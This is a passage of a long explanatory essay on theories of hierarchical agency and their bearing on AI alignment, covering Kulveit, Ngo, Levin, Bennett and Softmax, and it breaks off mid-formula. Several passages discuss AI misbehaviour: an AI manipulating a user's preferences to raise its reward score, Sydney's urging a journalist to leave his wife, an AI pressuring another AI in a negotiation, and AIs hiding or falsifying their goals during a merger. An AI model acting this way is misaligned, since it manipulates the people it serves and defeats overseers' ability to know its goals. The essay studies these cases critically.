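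Following the rule's output is dangerous in a different way, because a capable AI could learn how the rule works and change its inputs. If someone asks for help to be more productive at work, one effective method is to make them care less about friends, family, sport and art. In the Saturday example, an AI might gain by making H more consistent. Suppose its training rewards the average satisfaction of H's parts. With three parts, the best available score is 1. If the AI talks H out of caring about art and company, only the sporty part is left, and a trip to the gym scores 3. A ban on changing H's preferences would not be a good answer either, since people's preferences develop over time and most people want them to. It is hard to say which changes are acceptable.

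Kulveit and Hadshar reinterpret the case of Sydney, the chatbot that urged a journalist to leave his wife. The journalist presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a great story, which Sydney gave him. Microsoft seems to have instructed the model to be engaging as well as inoffensive, and its declaration of love was engaging. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that almost any behaviour counts as aligned with somebody's wishes if nobody has specified how to resolve conflicts between wishes. They don't conclude that Sydney was well aligned. This is a fair criticism of loose definitions of alignment, though a developer could answer it for a particular product by ranking its instructions, without a general theory of agents.

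The obvious remedy, giving the parts more time and intelligence to bargain, could shift the balance between them, because some values may be harder to compute than others. Differences in belief can shift it too. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved that when a machine serves several players with different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy must come to favour the player whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. Suppose two players start with equal weight, and each day one has given what happens a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6. Their relative weight changes by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 a day, so after ten days the better forecaster has about 58 times the other's weight. Both could accept this in advance, since each expects to forecast well. Kulveit and Hadshar find the result "somewhat cruel" when the players are parts of a person, because a part could lose its say by being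 bad at prediction. Parts with simple values would also have more computation to spare for forecasting.

Kulveit and Hadshar are more sympathetic to coherent extrapolated volition, an old proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of the Prague group's approach. Roughly, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Kulveit and Hadshar think the proposal addresses the right problem, but nobody has turned it into equations or a training objective.

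### Kindness to the parts

Kulveit would most like to define a superagent's kindness to its subagents. He thinks people differ in how they handle their inner conflicts. In some people, one set of motives suppresses the rest, somewhat like a dictatorship. He tries to let his various desires benefit from being part of the whole and come to trust it. A formal definition would distinguish these cases even when behaviour looks the same from outside, and would apply equally to a state and its citizens. Under one candidate definition, a kind superagent leaves its subagents more empowered than they would be alone, but he told Filan that how to measure empowerment is an open question.

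The definition would matter most for parts that the whole no longer needs. A company has practical reasons to treat people well while it relies on them to do its thinking, but those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work.

One reader suspected that alignment researchers rely too much on mathematics, since economists and psychologists use formal models for parts of a system but seldom for the whole. Kulveit replied that developers can train a language model to reduce a precisely defined distance between its predictions and real text, or they could tell it in English to become less surprised by what it reads and have a model judge its progress. The English version depends on how a model happens to represent the word "surprised", and heavy training could exploit any flaw in that representation. He expects "be kind" to have the same weakness. This is a good reason to want a mathematical definition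 of kindness, but there may not be a natural one like the one probability theory provides for surprise.

### When two players are not one agent

Kulveit admits that, beyond Dennett's test of usefulness, he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real superagent from a mere collection of agents. A reviewer of his post proposed a more exact test, using a toy model the reviewer calls "extremely simplistic". An agent makes a decision, and the outcome depends on that decision and on the state of the world. The agent counts as having intent if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make its actual decision the single best one available. Under those beliefs, the state of the world may depend on the decision. To test a group, one treats the members' decisions as a single joint decision and everyone outside the group as part of the world.

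The review applies this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. Each player can choose heads or tails or flip a fair coin, and in this example both flip.

Each player, considered alone, has intent. Suppose the player who wants a match believes the opponent will somehow counter any definite choice, showing tails against heads and heads against tails. Choosing heads or tails then wins with probability 0, while flipping the coin wins with probability 1/2, so flipping is the single best decision. The opponent can likewise believe that the first player will match any definite choice.

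Taken together, they do not. The pair has nine joint decisions, and no one outside it affects the result. If both flip, each of the four outcomes (HH, HT, TH and TT) has probability 1/4, so the joint decision is worth

(u(HH) + u(HT) + u(TH) + u(TT))/4,

where u is whatever utility one ascribes to the pair. An average is never higher than the largest number in it, and the pair could have produced the best of the four outcomes for certain by choosing it directly. Flipping can at most tie, so no utility function makes it the single best decision. If one player had simply shown heads and the other tails, the pair would have had collective intent, because a utility of 1 for HT and 0 for everything else explains the choice.

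The model shows that a set of agents need not itself be an agent, even when every member acts for a reason. Whether it is one depends partly on what lies outside the group. Suppose two guards flip coins to choose their patrols so that a burglar cannot predict them. Because the burglar is part of the world outside the group, the guards can believe that he would exploit any definite plan, so flipping coins can be their single best joint decision. The coin flips then show collective intent, which seems right.

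The model is still underdeveloped as a theory of hierarchical agency. Its definition is permissive, since strange beliefs can rationalise a great many decisions, and it doesn't describe how a group changes its members. The reviewer was not fully convinced that the hierarchical framing matters, but thought that a good account of when a group counts as one agent might make self-unalignment less worrying. If the parts of a person form a single agent, an AI could perhaps be aligned with that agent and ignore the parts. The holiday and productivity examples suggest that this would not fully resolve the worry, because an AI could still change the parts and so change the agent they form.

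### Existing fields and different scales

Organisational economics already studies vertical relations, as one reader pointed out when the group launched. It includes much game theory about firms and their employees, managers and contractors. Outside that field, Santa Fe Institute's *Research brief* (2024) describes simulations of command hierarchies, which indicate that organisations need to give workers autonomy to do well in changing conditions. Such work can answer practical questions about hierarchies without a scale-free theory.

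Kulveit's levels differ from those of an organisation chart, though. A manager ranks above a worker, but both are parts of the company, which is the superagent. A higher level also does not imply more power. Kulveit's example is a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency as a whole but not much. Economic models of employment typically have an owner or manager bargain with a worker, a horizontal relation in Kulveit's sense. These models describe the pay rise well but the cult less well. The reader also observed that these fields have not found simple general solutions, perhaps because the phenomena are complicated. That is some evidence against the hope for a theory as simple as game theory.

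Another reader warned against assuming that agents and subagents interact by the same rules, because in physics the rules can change completely between small and large scales. Kulveit asks only for the same type of object at each level, a weaker requirement, and game theory already treats both people and countries as players even though countries interact very differently from people. But the theory would have to describe relations between levels in general, and it could describe little if the relation between cells and a body had nothing in common with that between citizens and a state. People are also more agent-like than most companies or crowds, and groups form and dissolve all the time, so a usable theory may need to allow for degrees of agency and a changing set of agents.

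### What the group has proved

The group does not appear to have published a formalism that meets Kulveit's three requirements, or a theorem about superagents and their parts. The self-unalignment model states a problem without proving anything about it. In 2024 Kulveit told Filan that a paper loosely inspired by active inference would soon come out on interactions between agents with limited reasoning. This was probably the work by Hyland and colleagues on free-energy equilibria. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) describes such an equilibrium as a joint policy in which every agent minimises its expected free energy. It is related to game theory's Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

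This is a horizontal result, about agents on one level. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* also points out that a game may have many equilibria, and that in some of them a few agents control the others in ways that harm those others. The concept does not rank these outcomes, so it leaves Kulveit's question about kindness open.

The rest of the group's output is mostly conceptual or experimental, including later experiments on what AI models identify with. By 2024 it was also using its own software, InterLab, to study how language models negotiate or combine their preferences. In one toy case, a car sale, the seller's AI tells the buyer's AI that the deal is wonderful and that it must accept. The buyer's AI may obey if it was trained to be helpful to everyone. Kulveit hopes to use such experiments to test a theory of hierarchical agency, if the group finds one.

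## Richard Ngo's theory of agents as coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, is also looking for a scale-free theory of agents. He proposes coalitional agency, the idea that an agent is a coalition of subagents that both compete and cooperate, and that most of those subagents are coalitions too. He introduced the idea in *Coalitional agency* (2024) and gave a more detailed sketch in March 2025.

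Ngo began with a conflict between protecting goals and learning. An agent usually has good reason to protect its goals, because it will stop pursuing them once they change. But learning can undermine the concepts it uses to think about them. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who most wants their soul to reach heaven but later concludes that souls do not exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Expected utility theory offers little guidance, because it keeps goals separate from beliefs and takes the utility function as given. Ngo suggests treating goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves and bargain over how the whole agent changes. A goal may then keep some influence because it secured that influence early on, as Ngo thinks his childhood goals have done.

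Active inference combines beliefs and goals, but as Ngo understands it, the theory describes an agent as cooperative internally and strategic only towards other agents, so it treats one level differently from the rest. He wants a theory in which the parts of a mind can bargain and compete as people do.

### Dividing ten cakes

Economists' standard answer to what a group of expected utility maximisers should become is Harsanyi's theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and that the group never goes against a unanimous preference. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, though the theorem does not fix the weights.

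Ngo illustrates the problem he sees with two people, Alice and Bob, who each value cake linearly, so that a tenth cake is worth as much as the first. Suppose they have ten cakes, Alice gets a of them, and her utility has twice the weight of Bob's. The group then maximises

2a + (10 − a) = 10 + a,

which is highest when Alice gets all ten. Any advantage in weight, however small, has the same effect. With equal weights the sum is 10 for every division, so the group is indifferent and the smallest bribe could tip it either way. No choice of weights makes the group prefer five cakes each to both extremes.

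This result depends on the linear utilities. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their number of cakes, so that each further cake adds less. The group now maximises 2√a + √(10 − a), where a is the number of cakes Alice gets. One more cake for Alice adds about 1/√a to this sum, and one fewer for Bob subtracts about 1/(2√(10 − a)). These are equal at a = 8, so Alice gets eight cakes and Bob gets two. With equal weights they get five each. Most people value most goods more like this than linearly, so weighted sums are more flexible than the original example suggests.

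Utility functions also describe attitudes to risk. Someone with linear utility is indifferent between a guaranteed five cakes and a 50% chance of all ten. *Total utilitarianism is fine* therefore objects that such agents do not prefer the safe, even split. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that they may even prefer an arrangement that gives everything to one of them. Suppose two such people's combined money will buy 12 cakes for whichever of them turns out to be cheaper to supply, or 8 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper. If they split the money evenly, each gets 6 or 4 cakes, an average of 5. If they spend it all on the cheaper person, each gets 12 or none, an average of 6.

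Ngo accepted this but replied that the deal fails once bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob both have a reason to lie about what their cakes cost. Whoever learns that no more cake is coming has a reason to break the agreement. An ally of Alice's could also offer cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her. This argument is better than the original, but it is about trust and enforcement, which Harsanyi's theorem does not address.

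### Fairness and the independence axiom

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes, which seems fair. But an expected utility maximiser can never prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes, since the utility of the toss is the average of their utilities. This follows from the independence axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. Under the axiom, an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer "C with probability p, otherwise B" to "C with probability p, otherwise A".

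Scott Garrabrant, who developed Cartesian frames, rejects this axiom, and his reasons strongly influenced Ngo. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, must choose a city. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. There is also an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would like best. The following utilities fit the story.

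| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Garrabrant's alternative, geometric rationality, in effect multiplies the members' expected utilities, whereas Harsanyi adds them. If California were not an option, the couple would choose Boston, whose product is 4, against 3 for Atlanta. With California possible, they need a fallback in case the offer does not come. If the fallback is Boston, Alice expects 1 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, for a product of 8.8. If it is Atlanta, Alice expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and Bob expects 8.2, for a product of about 11.5. They choose Atlanta as the fallback because Bob already does so well if the offer comes. This violates independence, since the possibility of California changes their choice between Boston and Atlanta. A couple that added its utilities would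 choose Boston in both cases.

The usual objection is that a trader could exploit them by waiting until the offer fails and then charging a penny to switch the plan from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are following a plan they judged fair in advance. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable, and notes that several established alternatives to expected utility theory relax it.

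Two other objections are harder to dismiss. One critic observed that the same choice would satisfy the axiom if the couple's utility function could depend on whether the offer came. Another proposed that Bob should compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which could leave both better off. Garrabrant answered that he was assuming the couple could not compensate each other efficiently. This assumption is plausible for a choice of where to live, but it makes the case for dropping the axiom depend partly on practical limits to bargaining, as Ngo's reply about the cakes does.

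### Four ways to combine agents

Ngo compares four things a group of maximisers could become. Suppose Alice and Bob open a bakery. They could write a full policy, which specifies what to do in every situation. It can be Pareto-optimal, but only for situations they thought of, so it doesn't cover an unforeseen flour shortage.

They could instead create a single expected utility maximiser, such as a manager who maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The manager can rank any outcome, including those of a flour shortage, and is easy to predict. But the weighted sum cannot account separately for fairness between the two owners. It is also hard to set up honestly, because the owners can usually learn each other's utilities only by asking. With square-root utilities and equal weights, each owner should get five of every ten cakes. If Bob convinces the manager that cake means twice as much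 to him as it does, he gets eight.

The owners could also use a decision procedure, such as scoring every proposal from 0 to 10 and adopting the one with the highest total. They can set this up themselves and apply it to new problems. However, each owner gains by exaggerating their scores, and an outsider cannot easily summarise how the bakery will behave, because a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own.

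Ngo favours an incentive-compatible procedure, meaning one in which each participant does best by following it honestly. His main example is sharing a cake, where Alice cuts and Bob chooses. If Alice knows nothing about Bob's tastes, it is safest for her to cut two pieces that she values equally, and Bob should take the one he prefers. If she knows his tastes, she can sometimes do better with an uneven cut. Other simple candidates include voting between two options, putting a different participant in charge of each type of decision, and choosing at random who decides. Such procedures are flexible and resist manipulation, but they are hard to design and summarise.

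One critic thought incentive compatibility was too weak a condition to identify coalitions. The revelation principle, a standard result in mechanism design, implies that for any procedure in which participants behave strategically, there is an equivalent one in which honesty is best. The new procedure asks for everyone's preferences and then carries out their strategies for them, including any exaggeration they would have used. The critic would rather treat lying as something that makes a group less like a single agent. The principle shows that incentive compatibility alone cannot make a procedure fair or efficient, so these properties must come mostly from how the agents choose among procedures.

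Ngo thinks the agents should bargain over which decision procedure to use. Bargaining theory is normally used to select an outcome. The Nash bargaining solution, for example, is the outcome that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with having no deal. Ngo would apply such a solution to procedures instead, since agents cannot foresee every decision they will face. He knew of little existing work on this.

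### Markets, auctions and votes inside one mind

Ngo also starts from a single active inference agent and asks how it could cope with conflict among its parts. Here he defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that are roughly consistent with one another. A strict standard of consistency gives small clusters, such as a person's beliefs and desires about one object, while under a looser standard a cluster might be a whole ideology.

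When parts of such an agent make different predictions, the usual method is to average them, with more weight on the more confident ones. A part can manipulate this average by overstating its confidence. Suppose one part predicts that a party will last two hours and another predicts six, with equal confidence. The average is four. If the first part triples its stated confidence, the average falls to three.

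Ngo would combine subagents' beliefs through a prediction market instead of averaging them. A share in "the party will end by midnight" pays 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A subagent that thinks the probability is 0.75 can buy at a price of 0.60 and expect to gain 0.15 per share. Its purchases push the price up, and the price serves as the belief of the whole, as in logical induction. Subagents can specialise in what they know, and they profit from removing contradictions. If shares in an event and in its opposite together cost 1.10, a trader who sells one of each is guaranteed a profit of 0.10.

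Actions need a different mechanism. A subagent can profit from predicting one step of a complex plan, but to carry the plan out it must coordinate every step, so it needs temporary control of the whole agent. If control went to whichever subagent claimed the most valuable plan, all of them would exaggerate. Ngo's hunch is that they should bid for control in an auction, as in the model that Filan raised with Kulveit, with the winner paying its bid. A subagent that expects a reward of 5 and wins with a bid of 8 will lose 3 on average. This discourages overbidding, but a bidder can still gain by offering less than the plan is worth, and one reader suggested that some might overbid to mislead rivals and profit later.

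Values are harder to combine than beliefs because no event can settle a bet about them. Ngo proposes random-ballot voting, which other researchers had suggested for a "moral parliament" of ethical views. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Because the result is random, the method is not subject to Arrow's theorem, which limits how well any deterministic voting rule can combine rankings. The method also produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which the agent can compare with the likely results of each plan.

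Ngo particularly likes that random ballots reward compromise. Suppose one part of a person wants a holiday in the mountains and another wants the beach, and each has half the votes. Each part values its favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0, and a lake at 7. If both vote for their favourites, each gets 5 on average, but if both vote for the lake, each gets 7. Repeated deals like this could build coalitions out of smaller coalitions.

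But the deal needs enforcement. If one part breaks it and votes for the mountains while the other still votes for the lake, the first expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5 and the second only 3.5. The airlines that cut their fares faced the same problem. Ngo recognised in 2024 that agreements between subagents have no outside enforcer, and suggested that an agent might keep its past commitments so that its future selves will keep its present ones. He has not shown that agents would converge on this policy. He also concedes that random ballots encourage threats, since a voter can win larger concessions by starting from an extreme position.

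### The coalitional agency hypothesis

Ngo hypothesises that these two approaches converge. If expected utility maximisers bargained ideally over how to make decisions together, he expects that in many cases they would settle on something like this mixture of markets, auctions and votes. The resulting coalition would have the market's prices as its beliefs and the output of the vote as its goals. It would thus avoid the main drawback of most decision procedures, and it might meet Kulveit's requirement that a superagent also be an agent.

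Ngo cites as support Andrew Critch's theorem that a Pareto-optimal policy for players with different beliefs shifts influence to the better forecaster. The players in effect bet their influence on their predictions, which Ngo takes as a sign that bargaining leads to prediction markets by default. The theorem supports that part of the hypothesis but is irrelevant to auctions and random ballots. It also assumes that the policy is Pareto-optimal, and Ngo's critics use the same assumption to argue that the merged agent should be an ordinary maximiser.

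### The efficient-merger objection

The argument concerns two AIs that are deciding whether to merge. If some other merger would be better for both, they should choose that one, so the result must be Pareto-optimal. The AIs can also randomise between the results available to them, so the set of possible results is convex when plotted with one AI's expected utility on each axis. At any Pareto-optimal point, a straight line touches the set without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives a weight for each AI. The point maximises the sum of the two expected utilities under those weights, so an expected utility maximiser can reach it.

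Sometimes the AIs need to toss a coin before they merge. For example, one AI might be satisfied only if at least 60 per cent of all metal becomes paperclips, and another only if at least 60 per cent becomes staples. An AI that maximised a weighted sum of their utilities would typically put all its effort into one target, so the AI with the other target would refuse to merge. They can instead toss a coin they both trust and build an AI that pursues the winner's target. Where the edge of the set is curved, as with the square-root utilities, they can merge without a coin toss.

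Ngo replies that real agents cannot carry out arbitrary mergers, though he does not dispute the mathematics. In a marriage, each partner makes some decisions without consulting the other, and the results are sometimes inconsistent and so not Pareto-optimal. The couple could fix this by making one partner a dictator who promised to weigh the other's interests, but few people would accept this, because the dictator would have little reason to keep the promise. Ngo thinks countries tolerate the inefficiency of democratic competition for similar reasons.

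The critics answer that two AIs, at least, could jointly supervise the construction of a successor whose code both have inspected, then hand over their resources and shut down. Ngo thinks this would work only if the code contained an explicit utility function, which a neural network does not. Even then, before the merger, an AI could claim that it would be furious without extra cake and then modify itself to make this true, so that inspection would confirm the claim. The critics responded that very capable AIs might infer each other's original goals from historical records, or develop ways to reveal their internals reliably. Ngo doubts this, because AIs should get better at hiding their goals as others get better at detecting them.

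The disagreement is therefore about how well AIs will be able to verify one another's goals and commitments. If they can do this easily, the efficient-merger argument is strong and coalitions may be only a temporary stage. People, companies and states cannot do this now, so Ngo's account fits them better. Ngo accepts that simple, visible goals make mergers easier. Companies can merge partly because "maximise shareholder value" is easy to combine with itself, and royal marriages could unite countries because they reduced each country's interests to those of its ruler. One critic worried that this would push humans, and AIs that share human values, to simplify their goals before they understood them. Ngo agreed that he was looking for a way to get the benefits of simple goals without this premature simplification.

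### Other objections

Another reader argued that the coalition is unnecessary, because an individual agent can act as a coalition would by committing to use others' conclusions before knowing what they will be. Ngo compared this to dropping companies from economics because individuals could sign separate contracts. A company's staff policy governs thousands of relationships at once, and employees fight over it in ways that are hard to see from any single contract. This is a good defence of coalitions as a useful description, but it doesn't show that every agent is one, which was the reader's main concern.

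Some agents clearly are not coalitions. A simple chess program scores positions by a fixed rule and searches for the move that leads to the best score, without any subagents. Ngo accepts that some subagents also have no subagents of their own. One for picking up a cup might have a utility of 1 if it succeeds within a second, 0 if it fails and −10 if it knocks the cup over. He thinks coalitions become important when an agent has to form new concepts, because its parts may then understand the world in different terms. One part may produce a clever plan that another part cannot evaluate, although the second part's rules of thumb suggest that the plan will fail. A coalition can give weight to that warning without translating it. Ngo expects the distinction between a coalition and a maximiser to disappear for an agent that could calculate everything.

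The critic who raised the chess example also doubts that coalitions last, because subagents might pick a leader at random, which would turn the coalition into a maximiser. Ngo answers that this is far from Pareto-optimal, though that depends on the utilities. With square-root utilities, a coin toss for all ten cakes gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 1.58 each, while an even split gives them 2.24 each. With linear utilities, the two options are equally good. Ngo concedes that any coalition can slide into dictatorship, as countries often do, but argues that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. Another reader expects that advantage to vanish once AI can do most human work, since a dictator would no longer depend on the population.

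Several readers doubted that a theory of agency could be scale-free. Evolution selects the parts of an animal together, because they survive or die together, but selects members of a community more separately, so one would expect much more cooperation within animals than between them. Developers also usually train current AI systems one at a time, which again favours a particular level. Small communities, in which everyone knows everyone else, can do without the bureaucracy that large ones need. Another reader suggested that how far ahead an agent plans depends on how quickly competition could eliminate it, so a company will make ten-year investments only if no rival could bankrupt it sooner. A scale-free theory could include such differences as variables, but most of its useful predictions might then come from those variables and few from the shared framework.

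For AI safety, one critic wanted a theory that helps developers build agents with stable goals, and thought that conflict among imperfectly rational subagents would make stability hard to prove. Ngo sees a possible advantage in this conflict. A subagent that shared human aims could credibly threaten to warn people about the other subagents, which could give it influence over them. Both points are speculative because they assume that AI systems contain subagents capable of bargaining.

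### What has a proof

Several components of the theory have a firm mathematical basis, including Harsanyi's theorem, Critch's theorem, logical induction and the Nash bargaining solution. The closest thing to a formal version of Ngo's own theory is *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper he wrote with two researchers at the University of Chicago. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, use the log probabilities as its utilities, and ask when every member gains from joining a group.

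They prove that if a group simply picks one member's distribution by random ballot, with each member's chance proportional to their weight, no member can gain unless another loses. So in this model, random ballots could benefit everyone only through the bargaining that Ngo hopes they will encourage.

The paper does not model that bargaining, or any markets or auctions. Lee and colleagues mostly combine agents through a weighted sum of their utilities, as Harsanyi did, and then convert the sum back into probabilities. They take each member's distribution as given, so no member can lie about it. The paper therefore leaves out strategic behaviour, Ngo's main reason for rejecting weighted sums.

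The coalitional agency hypothesis remains a conjecture, and Ngo called his work on it "vague and tentative" in 2025. Nobody appears to have specified which agents would bargain, which procedures they could choose from, or how close the outcome must come to his mixture of mechanisms. Without those details, mathematicians have no definite statement to prove or refute.

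## Living organisms as a model of alignment between levels

Kulveit and Ngo are still looking for a theory of agents made of agents. Every animal is a working example of such an agent. A human body contains some 30 trillion cells, and nearly all of them do what the body needs for decades. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, thinks this results from a general process by which small agents combine into larger ones. The company Softmax hopes to reproduce such a process in AI systems.

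### The size of a goal

One of Levin's central ideas is that each level of a body solves its own problems. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) describes organs, cells and networks of molecules as competent in their own settings. When a salamander loses a leg, for example, cells at the stump rebuild it and stop when it is complete, whether the cut was at the foot or near the hip. No single cell plans the leg, but by Dennett's test the tissue is an agent whose goal is a whole leg, and its cells are agents too.

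Levin also measures an agent's reach by the size, in space and time, of the goals it can pursue. He calls the region these goals cover the agent's cognitive light cone. A bacterium responds to the sugar around it over a few seconds, a dog may guard a garden all afternoon, and a person may work to prevent a famine on another continent. The measure doesn't depend on what the agent is made of, so it can put a cell, an animal and a company on one scale. It also doesn't depend on whether the goals are good, so a would-be conqueror has a large cone too.

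*Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) argues that descriptions of cells as having goals should be judged by whether experiments can test them and whether they lead to new discoveries. This answers the possible objection that such descriptions are only metaphors. The position is close to Dennett's, but it sets a higher standard than convenience.

### Cancer as a shrinking self

The usual explanation of cancer is that mutations allow some cells to outgrow their neighbours, a kind of evolution inside the body. Levin's explanation starts from electricity. Every cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and channels called gap junctions let charged atoms and small molecules pass directly between neighbours. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) proposes that these channels set the size of a cell's goals.

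While the channels are open, a change in one cell soon reaches the next, so the cells in effect share information about their past. A network of cells can sense and act over greater distances than one cell can, and it has more capacity for memory and prediction, so it can pursue a large goal, such as building an organ. If the channels close, the isolated cell no longer receives the signals that tied it to that goal. It returns to the goals of a single-celled organism, which are to feed, divide and move somewhere better. It treats the rest of the body as its surroundings, and a tumour grows and spreads. On this account, the cell's self has shrunk from an organ to one cell, but the cell is no more selfish than before.

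If this is right, doctors might treat some cancers by reconnecting cells instead of killing them. Brook Chernet and Levin tested a related idea in frog embryos in 2013. They injected cancer-causing genes, which produced tumour-like growths whose cells had abnormal voltages. When they also added ion channels that restored the normal voltage, significantly fewer growths formed. So tumour formation depends on cells' electrical state as well as their genes. But the experiment did not measure goals. The effect also depended on a protein that transports butyrate, a small molecule that influences gene activity, so chemistry may explain the result without the idea of a self.

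For alignment, the hypothesis suggests that a part can turn against the whole just by losing contact with the larger goal, without acquiring a new hostile one.

### The Law of the Stack

In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett of the Australian National University makes the most formal argument that AI developers should copy organisms. He describes any system as a stack of layers, each of which is a behaviour of the layer below. For example, organs are something cells do, and software is something hardware does. In a body every layer adapts, because even a single cell can pursue goals by various means. In most current AI, only the software adapts, while the chip and its instruction set stay fixed.

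Bennett measures adaptability by the weakness of a policy, which is roughly how much it leaves open. Suppose each statement about a robot arm with three joints lists some joints that are locked and leaves the others unspecified. The policy "lock joint 1" fits four statements (joint 1 alone, joints 1 and 2, joints 1 and 3, and all three), so its weakness is 4. "Lock joints 1 and 2" has a weakness of 2, and "lock all three" a weakness of 1. Bennett argues that when two policies fit past experience equally well, the weaker one is more likely to suit new situations because it imposes fewer unnecessary constraints. In Bennett's earlier experiments, a system that selected weaker policies outperformed one that selected simpler policies by 110 to 500 per cent.

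The theorem, which Bennett calls the Law of the Stack, connects two neighbouring layers. Each behaviour that the lower policy leaves open supplies at most one word of the higher layer's vocabulary. With n words, the higher layer can form at most 2ⁿ statements, since each word is either in a statement or not. This gives

U + C ≤ 2ᵂ,

where W is the weakness of the lower policy, C is the number of correct outputs at the higher layer, and U is the higher layer's utility, meaning how many behaviours its weakest correct policy allows beyond those C. In the robot example, the limit is 16 if one joint is locked, 4 if two are and 2 if all three are. A rigid lower layer therefore leaves the higher one little room to adapt.

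The proof assumes that each layer has a finite vocabulary built in this way from the layer below. The wider conclusion also depends on defining intelligence as efficiency, so that a system is more intelligent if it adapts with less data and energy. Bennett accepts that if intelligence meant performance across many tasks, current language models would arguably surpass many biological systems.

Even with these assumptions, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so a weak lower policy makes adaptability possible but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't require the lower layer to change. A general-purpose processor is fixed, yet it can run an enormous range of programs. If a fixed layer left just 100 behaviours open, the limit would be 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰, which would hardly restrict anything. Bennett also argues that an adaptable lower layer can change which behaviours are available.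 This is plausible, but it is a separate argument from the inequality.

There is some suggestive evidence from an experiment in which a cluster of living brain cells, connected to the video game Pong, learned from fewer examples than standard reinforcement learning did. Bennett notes that people had tuned this hybrid system heavily. Bennett uses the other cases, such as drone swarms that survive the loss of any member because they have no leader, to build intuition. Bennett proposes simulations that vary how much control is delegated, and comparisons of fixed with reconfigurable hardware, but has not run these tests.

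### When control causes the break

Bennett also has a version of the cancer case, in which a part breaks away because the whole constrains it too much, rather than because it has lost contact, as in Levin's account. Parts can act as a whole only if some policy is acceptable to all of them. Suppose a clinic needs two nurses at once, but one can work only from Monday to Wednesday and the other only from Wednesday to Friday. They can share Wednesday. If the clinic then bans Wednesday shifts, no schedule works, and it can continue only by dropping one of them. The nurse who leaves is free of the clinic's constraints and may pursue aims that conflict with it.

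Bennett infers that designers should remove every constraint that is not strictly necessary, and warns that AI regulation could cause the rogue behaviour it is meant to prevent. The model shows how this could happen but not that it is likely, because constraints that are too loose can also fail to produce the desired collective behaviour, as Bennett acknowledges. Bennett also says that what counts as strictly necessary is a value judgement, so a regulator cannot determine from the theorem which rules to drop.

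### Softmax's games

Emmett Shear, who founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, started Softmax with David Bloomin and Adam Goldstein. Goldstein had studied cell signalling in Levin's laboratory. The mission statement *Align to flourish* (Softmax, 2025) calls the company's aim organic alignment, in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. It contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules. Hierarchical alignment fails when the person or the rules are wrong, and a subordinate smarter than its superior will meet such cases more often. Softmax concludes that control works best on weak AI, where people need it least.

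This is a serious objection to blind obedience, but organic alignment has a corresponding problem. If a capable AI and the people around it disagree about what would help the group flourish, the AI may be wrong, and without a hierarchy nobody has the authority to correct it.

Softmax planned to train agents by reinforcement learning in simple game worlds until small groups learned to align. Each successful group would then count as one larger agent and train alongside other groups, and the cycle would repeat until the agents could join groups that included people. The company's first test was the Alignment League Benchmark, a set of games that measure how good a teammate an agent is. In the opening game, Cogs vs Clips, agents on an asteroid must gather resources, manage energy and defend their colony. They can communicate only by moving and by displaying symbols such as a heart. Each team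 gets a single score, but because the benchmark assigns agents to teams at random, an agent whose teams consistently score higher is probably the reason they do.

The design separates teamwork from individual skill fairly well. It is less useful for studying how shared goals form, because the score gives every member the same goal from the start. An agent that cared only about points would cooperate as much as one that cared about its team. Softmax left for later versions the harder tasks, in which agents must develop shared goals or include people in their teams.

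The company has since changed direction somewhat. The benchmark's software, *cogames* on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, now contains only a notice that it has been replaced by Coworld, the platform for what Softmax described in October 2026 as "a universe of multiplayer games" for people and their coding agents. Cogs vs Clips is still one of these games. In another, listed in Softmax's *Division standings*, language-model agents bargain, give one another tokens and elect a consul, who taxes everyone and divides the proceeds. The agent with the most tokens wins. This game tests negotiation under conflicting interests, but a player can win by keeping promises or by breaking them.

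As of November 2026, Softmax had more than 20 staff and was hiring, according to its page *Who we are*, and Goldstein had moved to the board. Most of the works in its *Essays and research* are essays on its ideas. Softmax does not appear to have published experimental results showing that its agents come to share a goal, or that a group of them can act as a single agent at the next level.

### Shared genes and expendable cells

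Evolution gives cells a reason to cooperate that AI agents and people lack. Under Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, natural selection favours costly help when

r × b > c,

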